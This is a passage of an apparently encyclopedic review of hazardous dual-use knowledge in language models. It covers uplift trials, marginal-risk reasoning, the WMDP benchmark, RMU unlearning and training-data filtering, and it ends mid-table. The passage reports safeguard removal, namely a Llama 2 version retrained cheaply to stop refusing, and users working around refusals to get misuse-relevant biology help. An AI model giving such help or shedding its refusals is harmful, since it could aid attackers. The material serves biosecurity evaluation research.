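# Hazardous dual-use knowledge in large language models

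## What the concern is and what to compare it with

Hazardous dual-use knowledge is knowledge with legitimate uses that could also help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Virologists who develop vaccines need to know what makes a virus spread, and people who protect computer networks need to know how intruders get in. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have learned a lot of this knowledge from the papers, textbooks, manuals and code in their training data. Since 2023, researchers, developers and governments have disagreed about whether this makes attacks more likely. They disagree partly about the evidence, but largely because they compare the models with different things.

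A language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Increasingly, they also connect it to tools that let it search the web or run programs it writes.

### How a model could help an attacker

An attacker might use a large language model to find information, as they would a search engine. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) lists abilities that search engines lack: a model can combine many sources, explain them to a beginner, and raise points the user did not know to ask about. A model can also help correct mistakes. Someone whose experiment has failed can describe what happened and get a list of likely causes that fits their case more closely than any existing web page would.

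A model can help more with an attack in computing than in biology, because the work happens on a computer. A model that writes and runs code can carry out part of the attack. In biology, somebody still has to physically make and test a design to find out whether it works, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026).

Researchers use *uplift* to mean how much better people do at a task with a model than with other resources alone, usually the internet. Uplift depends on the person and the task as much as on the model. An expert may gain nothing from a model that only gives her information she already has. A beginner using the same model may get much further, or may follow a confidently stated error that the expert would have caught.

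### Biological design tools

Public discussion often fails to distinguish language models from *biological design tools*, Sandbrink's term for software that learns from biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences and structures, and helps scientists design new proteins or other biological agents. Sandbrink argues that language models mostly give more people access to what experts can already do, while design tools mostly extend what a skilled group could do, perhaps as far as making pathogens worse than natural ones. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many from 2023–2024 as from the previous four years.

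In 2022 Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues described an experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug-discovery company. Their software generates candidate drug molecules and normally penalises predicted toxicity, but for the experiment they made it reward toxicity instead. It produced 40,000 candidates in under six hours on a 2015 Mac, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The candidates included known chemical weapons and many new structures that the software scored as more toxic than an existing nerve agent.

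The team made and tested none of these molecules. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, objected that past weapons programmes have repeatedly found that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug design, says the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such software, but not whether the molecules were really toxic. The experiment showed even less about chatbots, because the software was not a language model and its users were professional drug designers who worked with it every day.

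But the separation is becoming less clear. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, describes language-model agents that may increasingly run several biological tools in one workflow. Someone who could not operate a design tool might then ask a model to do it.

### The warnings of 2023

Concern about language models in particular developed over a few months. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, June 2023) describes a class exercise at MIT. Students and instructors without scientific training formed three groups of three or four, and each group had an hour to see whether chatbots, including GPT-4, would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate viruses, pointed to published protocols, and suggested where to get materials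 and whom to hire for work the students could not do themselves. They refused only occasionally. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic agents "widely accessible" as soon as someone credibly identified them.

An hour in a classroom is limited evidence for that claim, and the authors called it a "qualitative classroom exercise", without detailed records or repeated prompts. They also conceded that none of the four viruses was especially likely to cause a deliberate pandemic. The bigger problem is that every group had the chatbots and none worked with the internet alone. Students could use search engines on their own devices, but without an internet-only group for comparison, the exercise cannot show how much the chatbots contributed.

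The following month, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes Claude, raised the concern before the US Senate. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) describes six months of research that Anthropic conducted with biosecurity experts. Amodei said that some steps toward biological harm involve knowledge "that cannot be found on Google or in textbooks", and that the models of the day could fill in some of these steps, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw a "substantial risk" that models would be able to fill in all the missing pieces unless suitable safeguards were in place.

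The condition affects how to check the forecast, whose window, mid-2025 to mid-2026, has now closed. Anthropic had already added safeguards by the time Amodei spoke, so the absence of an attack would not refute him. One can still check whether models became able to supply the missing steps. The forecast's starting point is harder to check, because he gave the findings only in outline and offered to share the details with senators in private.

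In October some of the MIT researchers turned to *open-weight models*, whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes a hackathon for 17 people, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. Over one to three hours the participants asked how to obtain a historical pandemic virus, and were told to make their pretended malice obvious. They questioned both the ordinary version of Meta's Llama 2 and a version that outside developers had retrained, for about $200, to stop refusing. The ordinary version almost always refused, while the modified one nearly always tried to help. No participant got enough information to obtain the virus, although one came very close.

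Here too there was no internet-only group, since all participants had web search and both models. Because the hackathon compared one model with another, it is a fair test of how easily safeguards can be removed, but it measures uplift poorly. The researchers later found that the modified model could supply every piece of information participants had missed "if asked the correct (overtly malicious) question". But knowing the correct question is part of the expertise that a beginner lacks. Participants also lost considerable time to scientific references that the models had made up.

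### Marginal risk

The missing comparison is the centre of the analysis by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. *Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds to what attackers could already do without it. The authors wrote about open-weight models, because a developer who releases weights cannot call them back, does not normally see how people use them, and cannot stop anyone from removing the safeguards. Their six steps would work for other models as well:

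1. Name the threat. The analyst specifies who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would misuse the model, since a lone hacker and a state agency will go about it differently.
2. Describe the existing risk. Criminals sent fraudulent emails long before chatbots could write them.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical (spam filters) and legal.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. With the existing risk and defences in view, the analyst can see where a model only repeats what is on Wikipedia, where current defences would stop the misuse anyway, and where something new has appeared.
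5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps using the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for instance about how fast models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published analyses of misuse against these steps and judged six incomplete. They found four of the six steps missing from the hackathon paper, including the existing risk and the evidence of added risk. They added that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong, but it cannot establish on its own that the risk has gone up.

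Using this method, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open-weight models considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. They judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers had long had tools for that and defenders could use the models too. The judgement on software flaws dates from February 2024 and rests on the assumption that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence, which has to be checked again with each new generation of models.

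### Is the information already public?

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that the marginal risk in biology was low, partly because attackers can already get the information. Studies by RAND and OpenAI had compared people who had a model and the internet with people who had only the internet, and neither found statistically significant uplift. Information is also only an early stage of an attack. An attacker still has to turn an idea into biological data and the data into a live agent, then grow, test and release it, which requires materials, equipment and trained people.

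These points reinforce each other. If an attack succeeds only when every stage succeeds, its overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose, purely for illustration, that nine in ten would-be attackers could already find the information they need. If a perfect source of information raised the chance at that stage from 0.9 to 1 and the later stages stayed as hard as before, the overall chance would rise by only a ninth.

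Developers have also used this argument. When scientists described in 2026 how chatbots had advised them on biological weapons, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic answered that the outputs reflected publicly available information and did not enable real-world harm, though they acknowledged continuing risks (SFist, *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons*, 2026).

The usual reply is that a tutor helps more than a search result does. Gopal and colleagues claimed that a model lets people understand a complex subject quickly and judge whether a plan is feasible, and that this affects what people do. They did not claim that their participants could not have found the material elsewhere. Sandbrink took an example from Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons. Its lead scientist had the relevant protocols for one laboratory step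 and still could not make it work. This failure can be read as support for Peppin and colleagues, since the documents were not enough, but Sandbrink argues that tailored instructions and help with troubleshooting might have helped him succeed. In the arithmetic above, such help would raise the chances of success at the later stages, which are low and have much more room to rise. How much a chatbot can raise them depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to write down.

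It also matters whether help makes a step easier or removes it. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) modelled a chain of steps, assuming that powerful actors are more likely to pass each step but that there are far more weak actors. A powerful actor is the likely culprit when the chain is long, but weaker actors quickly become the more likely culprits as the number of necessary steps falls.

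Two papers draw opposite conclusions from similar estimates of how many people are capable. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only 30,000 people in the world have the skills and materials, which they take as a sign of high barriers. Gopal and colleagues cite as many as 30,000 researchers with the skills to assemble an influenza virus to show how accessible the tools have become.

Peppin and colleagues gave a fair account of the evidence published as of December 2024, but it was thin. A small study that finds no significant uplift does not rule out a real effect, and they wrote that dismissing the risk would be irresponsible. Models also became more capable after that. *How to solve AI biosecurity* recounts that by April 2025 OpenAI had concluded its models were approaching the level the company calls high risk.

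### Choosing the baseline

Anyone who measures a model's marginal risk has to choose a baseline, meaning the resources attackers would have without that model. In 2023 the obvious baseline was the internet. Attackers can now also use older models, including open-weight ones that nobody can withdraw, and people disagree about whether the baseline should include them.

How much a model appears to add depends on what it is compared with. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of biological troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well as gpt-oss-120b, so by this measure its release added almost nothing to what anyone could already download.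 But the best models on the test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Compared with search engines alone, the models together may have added a good deal, which comparing them with each other would not show.

There is a sensible case for including older models in the baseline, because withholding a release that only duplicates what people can already get easily protects nobody and deprives legitimate users of it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) takes this view and rates the added risk of such a release as minimal, but notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with any baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with existing ones can be useful, but rejects it as the only test. For open-weight releases, it calls comparison with a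 developer's own previous release "a slippery slope".

Comparing each model only with the previous one can hide a large cumulative increase in risk. Suppose each new model makes an attacker's chance of success 10% higher, in relative terms, than it was with the previous model. After eight releases the chance has more than doubled, but developers who compared each model only with the last will never have recorded more than a 10% rise. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to the frog in slowly heating water. It proposes that companies or regulators first set a tolerable level of risk and measure every release against it. It adds that better defences could hold the marginal risk down even as uplift grows.

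A developer deciding on one more release can reasonably ask what it adds to the models already in circulation. Someone who wants to know whether language models have made an attack more likely needs a fixed baseline, such as the internet without language models. Either way, analysts should state which baseline they chose, as *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* does. The post gives a personal guess that open-weight models able to help amateurs significantly would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, relative to a world with no such open releases and with well-guarded closed models.

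### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people make 1,000 serious attempts at an attack over some period, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The expected number of successes is 1,000 × 0.0001, or 0.1. If a model raises the chance to 2 in 10,000, the expected number doubles to 0.2. "Twice as likely" and "one more success in 10,000 attempts" both describe this change, and which description seems right depends mostly on how much harm a single success would do.

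The calculation so far assumes the number of attempts is fixed. Sandbrink pointed out that more groups and individuals may attempt a laboratory feat if a model makes it look more achievable. The table shows what happens if attempts triple.

| Invented scenario | Attempts | Chance per attempt | Expected successes | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | about 10% |
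| Better chance only | 1,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 0.2 | about 18% |
| More attempts only | 3,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.3 | about 26% |
| Both | 3,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 0.6 | about 45% |

With both changes, the expected number of successes rises sixfold, although no individual attacker has become more than twice as likely to succeed. The last row probably overstates the increase, since it gives the newcomers the same chance of success as the people who would have tried anyway. If the 2,000 newcomers each have only a 0.5 in 10,000 chance, they add 0.1 expected successes, for a total of 0.3, which is still three times the starting figure.

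An uplift study can estimate only part of the risk a model adds. The researchers recruit the participants and assign the task, so at best they learn how the model changes the chance that an attempt succeeds. They would need evidence about how would-be attackers behave to learn whether more people would try.

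## Testing what a model knows and trying to remove it

Questioning a model is quicker and cheaper than recruiting people to use it, and sometimes makes recruiting them unnecessary, because a model that lacks the relevant knowledge can give users little of it. But the most direct questions would be dangerous to write down, so researchers use *proxy benchmarks*, which test knowledge that is close to, or needed for, a dangerous ability.

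### How WMDP works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions. It has 1,987 questions on cybersecurity, 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a total cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

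The writers chose topics using threat models, which describe the stages an attacker would have to get through. In biology, an attacker starts with an idea, then designs, builds and tests an agent, and finally releases it. A cyberattacker gathers information about a target, finds a weakness and writes code to exploit it, breaks in, and then keeps control without being noticed. The chemistry stages run from buying materials to using the weapon. The questions cover the stages unevenly. More than three-fifths of the cybersecurity questions are about finding and exploiting weaknesses, which Li and colleagues say is often the hardest stage of an attack.

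Within each stage, the writers looked for knowledge closely related to the dangerous part. Some questions cover a precursor, such as published research that someone would need to understand before attempting anything new. Others cover a neighbouring topic in the same field, or one component of a weapon that needs several. The writers hope that a model that does badly on these questions will also do badly on the related hazardous knowledge.

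### The hazard in publishing a test

An *information hazard* is a risk that comes from spreading true information. A test that directly measured dangerous knowledge would pose this risk, because people could learn that knowledge from its answer key.

Li and colleagues immediately dropped any question that experts flagged as sensitive. In biology and chemistry, which raised most of the concerns, two more experts judged every question. Lawyers then helped check the question set against US export controls. The biology writers also added nothing about releasing a pandemic agent beyond what was already in the historical material.

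The public test leaves out the knowledge that people worry about most, so its value depends on whether scores on the remaining questions predict that knowledge. Li and colleagues checked this by testing a small open-weight model, Zephyr-7B, on 122 sensitive biology questions that they had removed from the test and kept private. The model scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after they tried to remove its hazardous knowledge. This supports using the public test as a proxy, but the evidence comes from only one model and one removal method. Both sets of questions were also multiple-choice, so the check only compares two versions of the same kind of test, one more sensitive than the other.

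Keeping everything secret also has drawbacks. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the biological tests of eight AI developers. The developers gave so little detail about their unpublished tests that outsiders could not tell what the results meant. Some of the missing details, such as the range of possible scores, seemed unlikely to help an attacker.

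### Unlearning with RMU

WMDP was also designed to measure *unlearning*, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. A model trained to refuse still has the knowledge, and a user who bypasses the refusal can get it. Li and colleagues wanted to remove the knowledge so that even these users could not get it.

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) is a method for removing hazardous knowledge from a language model. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer turns a token into a long list of numbers, its *activations*, and later layers build on these. On hazardous text, RMU pushes the activations of one fairly early layer towards a random direction and makes them unusually large, so that later layers can't use them. On benign text, it keeps the activations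 close to their original values.

Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from both aims:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

L_forget = the average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over tokens t in hazardous text

L_retain = the average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over tokens t in benign text

The symbols mean:

- h(t): the chosen layer's activations for token t in the model under training.
- h₀(t): the same layer's activations in an untouched copy of the original model.
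- u: a random vector of length 1, drawn once and then fixed.
- c: a number that sets how large the target activations are (6.5 for Zephyr-7B).
- α: the weight on preserving benign knowledge (1,200 for Zephyr-7B).
- ‖ ‖²: the squared distance between two sets of activations.

Both averages run over the tokens in each document and then over documents. RMU changes only the chosen layer and the two before it.

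For biology, the hazardous text was the papers that the question writers had used. For cybersecurity, it was passages from public code repositories. The benign text came from Wikipedia. RMU never trains on the questions themselves, but it does train on the sources of the biology questions, so the biology score is a fairly easy test of the method. The team did not try to remove chemistry knowledge, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability.

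They measured that damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects. The table gives Zephyr-7B's results as percentages of correct answers. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Test | Before RMU | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 | 31.2 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 | 28.2 |
| WMDP chemistry (not targeted) | 45.8 | 45.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 | 57.1 |
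| MMLU college biology | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 | 25.9 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 |

RMU did much better than the three older methods that Li and colleagues tried. The older method that worked best on biology lowered the WMDP score only to 43.8%, and it also lowered the MMLU score by seven points.

Although Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU score fell by only one point, its score on ordinary virology fell to the level of guessing, and its computer security score fell by 20 points. Someone studying for a virology exam would get almost no help from the treated model. Li and colleagues acknowledged that RMU removes too much and suggested that developers give approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, the original model.

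### Correcting for guessing

The raw biology scores understate how much RMU removed, because guessing alone earns a quarter of the marks. Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions and guesses evenly among the four options on the rest. Its score s is then k + (1 − k)/4, which rearranges to:

k = (s − 0.25)/0.75

Before RMU, k is (0.637 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 0.52. Afterwards it is (0.312 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 0.08. The raw score roughly halved, but k, the estimated share of questions the model knows the answer to, fell by more than four-fifths.

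The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, but some WMDP questions can be answered in other ways. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions. The formula would convert that score to 28% of answers known, although the rule requires no knowledge of biology. The 52% for the original Zephyr-7B is therefore probably too high, since a model can pick up such patterns too. To avoid this problem, O'Brien and colleagues dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions.

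Li and colleagues designed RMU for closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, and warned that it did not protect open-weight models. Later work, which O'Brien and colleagues review, recovered much of the knowledge that RMU and similar methods had seemed to remove.

### Filtering the training data

*Data filtering* removes hazardous documents before training, so the model never learns from them. In principle, it suits open-weight models better than removing knowledge after training, because less hidden knowledge remains for anyone to recover. But the developer has to decide what to leave out before an expensive training run.

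O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed only in how the text was filtered. A first filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with hazardous biology. More than 90% of documents passed. The stricter version removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main training text. In the looser version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the specialised text used late in training and let some back in. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

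The filtered models did far worse than the unfiltered one on hazardous biology questions. When the team scored each possible answer separately, so that the models could not compare options, the filtered models did no better than chance.

The filtered models also withstood further training on hazardous biology text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best methods applied after training could withstand. Retraining on unrelated Wikipedia text, the sort of adaptation ordinary users do, did not change their scores, but it quickly undid the method O'Brien and colleagues chose for comparison.

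In absolute terms, 300 million tokens is a small amount, less than 0.1% of the models' original training data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to do this much retraining could cheaply do more. They expect getting suitable text to be the harder part, since experts would have to collect it. That seems plausible for a small group without specialists, but they did not test it.

The filtered models showed no loss of general ability. They did as well as the unfiltered one on MMLU without its biology subjects, on high-school and college biology, and on tests of common sense. But the team left virology and medical genetics out of the biology comparison because those subjects overlap with WMDP. The results therefore don't show that filtering does less damage than RMU to virology, the subject RMU damaged most. The models were also weak by 2025 standards. The team stopped training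 once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the WMDP biology questions.

Filtering fails when someone supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. Filtered models lacked the facts but answered well when given the summary, so a filtered model connected to a search engine can use whatever hazardous text it finds. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text, helped, but no combination of safeguards withstood every attack the team tried.

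O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search tool can find the information, a person could have found it too, which limits the uplift, though a filtered model could still act as a tutor. A filtered model's ability to use retrieved information could be useful for closed models, because a developer could filter the model for everyone and connect it to a library of dual-use material only for vetted users.

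### Follow-ups in 2026

Filtering whole documents removes harmless text along with harmful text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) addresses this by filtering individual tokens instead. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) extends filtering from chatbots to biological design tools. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins but not other proteins.

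Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used the discarded documents in training. They trained language models of up to about a billion parameters, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. After every 50 ordinary training steps on filtered text, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical text each model had to be trained on before it predicted such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. At the largest size, this took about 100,000 tokens with filtering alone and about 2.1 million with the new method. Adding RMU to filtering increased the amount needed by less than half.

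The 100,000 tokens are not directly comparable with the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance* because the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical prose, and O'Brien and colleagues measured whether it answers questions correctly. A model may pick up a field's style and vocabulary well before it learns the facts. Even so, 2.1 million tokens is very little text, and a 20-fold improvement on such weak resistance may not be enough for a published model. The advantage grew with model size, from about threefold in the smallest model, so larger models may do better.

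### Why a high WMDP score no longer separates the leaders

When Li and colleagues tested GPT-4, it already scored 82.2% on WMDP's biology questions. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares four open-weight models, which scored between 78.1% and 86.4%. The top two were 0.1 points apart, with a margin of error of almost two points on each score. When strong models bunch near the top like this, the benchmark is *saturated*, and differences between them may be due to chance. WMDP remains useful for checking whether unlearning or filtering has worked, because researchers are then looking for a low score.

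Another limitation is the style of the questions. Ho and Berg found that WMDP questions often resemble a science quiz. They judged the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, much more informative about real risk. The VCT covers problems that arise in laboratory work. A typical question describes an experiment, often with an image, and the test-taker must identify what caused the problem or what to do next.

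SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains how the organisation, which works to prevent pandemics, built the test. Sixty-eight virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who wrote them, and the team discarded any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. It also removed a small amount of material it judged too hazardous. This left 322 questions, 221 of them with images.

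The virologists who served as the human baseline could use the internet and answered only questions matched to their stated specialties. They averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the sets of questions they were given. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%.

Specialists did surprisingly badly on their own subjects. The answer key records what several virologists agreed on, and individual experts often missed it. SecureBio suggests that the models do well because they have learned from advice scattered across papers, forums and patents, which brings them closer to the consensus than one person's experience would. If so, part of the "tacit" knowledge in virology was already written down, but in many different places.

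Those scores are now out of date. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on December 2, puts OpenAI's newest model at about 61%, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. The model did equally well on a revised version of the test designed to be harder to game. The comparison with 2025 is approximate because the test has changed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with 279 questions. SecureBio also switched off OpenAI's biological classifiers and left refused questions out of the score, so the 61% measures what the model knows rather than what the public could get from it with the safeguards on.

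GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the virology test but lower on two other biology tests, and SecureBio saw no distinct jump in ability. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined many biology benchmarks and found that many tasks are no longer informative, while recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks, which experts think are more relevant to real risk. Flat scores on an old benchmark are therefore poor evidence that models have stopped improving.

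### What a knowledge score cannot show

Li and colleagues intended low WMDP scores to be more informative than high ones. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. *Deep Ignorance* found that models that failed the questions from memory could answer similar ones when given a page of text. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the testers also gave the model the search tools its users will have.

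The virology test comes closer to practical work, but in each question an expert has already noticed that something is wrong, decided which details matter and described them clearly. A beginner may not manage any of this, just as the participants in the 2023 hackathon did not know the correct question to ask. SecureBio partly accepts this objection but replies that tutorials and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point where such questions come up, though the scores don't measure how often that happens.

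Written answers also leave out the physical work. Ho and Berg point to manual skill, which people acquire by repetition, and access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to arrange secretly. They think sceptics may exaggerate the importance of manual skill, but they conclude that the tests make the danger plausible without providing strong evidence for it. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly warns that accuracy on written tasks may not predict performance in a *wet lab*, where people handle living or chemical material.

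Scores above the expert level are also hard to interpret because experts wrote the answer key. SecureBio found a few cases where several models consistently disagreed with the key. Either the models share a mistake or the key is wrong, and consulting more experts may not settle which.

Above all, these tests measure a model by itself, without the people who would use it. SecureBio asked some of the virologists whether a model that matched them on such problems would make them more productive, and almost all expected large gains. Yet all of them said they did not use language models in their work. A model's knowledge has no effect in a laboratory where nobody consults it, so measuring uplift requires trials with people, preferably doing laboratory work.

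## Testing whether the knowledge helps people in biology

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to do the same task with or without a language model, so that on average the two groups differ only in having the model. Unlike the MIT exercises of 2023, later studies made this comparison, but their results vary widely, partly because their designs differ.

### Designing an uplift trial

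Researchers have to decide whom to recruit, since results for beginners poorly predict what experts would gain. Most trials use a fixed baseline, in which the control group has the internet but no AI, rather than one that includes older models.

Developers can switch off a model's refusals for a trial to measure what the model is able to contribute. This is also realistic for an open-weight model, because users can remove its refusals themselves. A trial with refusals on comes closer to measuring the help that ordinary users of a closed model would get.

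Most studies have asked participants for written answers or plans, which they can produce without handling anything dangerous. Laboratory trials use harmless stand-ins for dangerous material to test whether people can also do the physical work, but these trials take longer and cost more.

The graders should not know which group produced the work. They can score it on a scale, which gives credit for partial progress, or record only whether the person succeeded. Success is closer to what matters in an attack, but if hardly anyone succeeds, researchers learn little about the difference between the groups.

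### The 2024 studies

RAND, an American research institute, tested whether language models helped people plan a biological attack. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest) describes the exercise, which used models from summer 2023 and had researchers play the attackers. Twelve teams of three people worked on four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had a language model. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan.

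Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless) for biological and operational feasibility. Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores into one:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

An attack needs both, so a plan that scores 5 on one and 1 on the other gets a viability of only 2.2, while one that scores 3 on each gets 3.

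The teams with a model averaged 3.30 and the internet-only teams 3.52, a difference of −0.22 points with a p-value of 0.64. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

With only four internet-only teams, the exercise could detect a difference of about one point on the nine-point scale, but nothing much smaller. The models also had their safeguards on, and one of them refused so many questions that its teams went back to searching the web. Differences between the teams probably mattered more than the models did. An extra team, skilled with language models but with no background in biology or military operations, got the highest score of all, 5.24. Mouton and colleagues credited its careful reading of published research rather than its use of the model. (Fewer experts scored this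 plan, and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores.)

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a larger study of 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone had up to five hours to complete five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Graders who did not know who had used the model scored the answers out of 10.

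Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 points for the students. The experts used a research-only version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. The experts may have gained more because they knew more biology or because their version answered more directly, and the study cannot separate these explanations.

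Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. Researchers who run many tests will see some apparent effects by chance, so they usually demand stronger evidence from each one. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the gain in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. The correction is normal practice in science, where the main worry is a false discovery, but OpenAI pointed out that missing a real danger in a safety test may be much worse than raising a false alarm.

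Even a significant result would have been hard to interpret, because nobody had established how many extra points on a written task would make an attack more likely. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because they tested models from 2023 and included no laboratory work.

### Novices at a computer

A more recent study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a large effect on written and computer-based work. It compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, using sets of biology problems that included the Virology Capabilities Test. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate. Scale Labs, which ran the study with SecureBio and university researchers, reports that these novices also beat trained experts on several of the tests. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants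 reported little difficulty in getting information relevant to misuse.

But the models often did better alone than the novices did with their help. The novices must have either asked some questions that failed to elicit correct answers the models could give, or rejected or garbled correct answers they received. A model's score when working alone can therefore overstate what a beginner will get from it, even when the whole task is done on a screen.

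These tasks also favour the models because they resemble the tests on which models already outscore virologists. A novice can therefore do well by submitting a model's answer without understanding it. This is real uplift for work that ends with a written answer, but in a laboratory she would have to act on the answer and notice if it was wrong.

### Novices in a laboratory

Early laboratory studies were very small. In a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees with no wet-lab experience tried to genetically modify a common laboratory bacterium, some with an AI reasoning model and some with only the internet. A trial with ten people can detect only a very large effect, so the pilot was mostly useful for learning how to run such a trial.

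The largest public trial so far took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The participants came to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use the internet, but with all AI tools blocked, including AI summaries in search results.

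Five tasks together modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. For safety, the researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so that nobody carried out the whole process. They told participants what to achieve but left them to find a method, learn to use the equipment and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. Participants could watch videos and read forums, but could not ask another person for help. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

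The preregistered main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The table gives the results for each task. A ratio above 1 favours the group with models.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
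|---|---|---|---|
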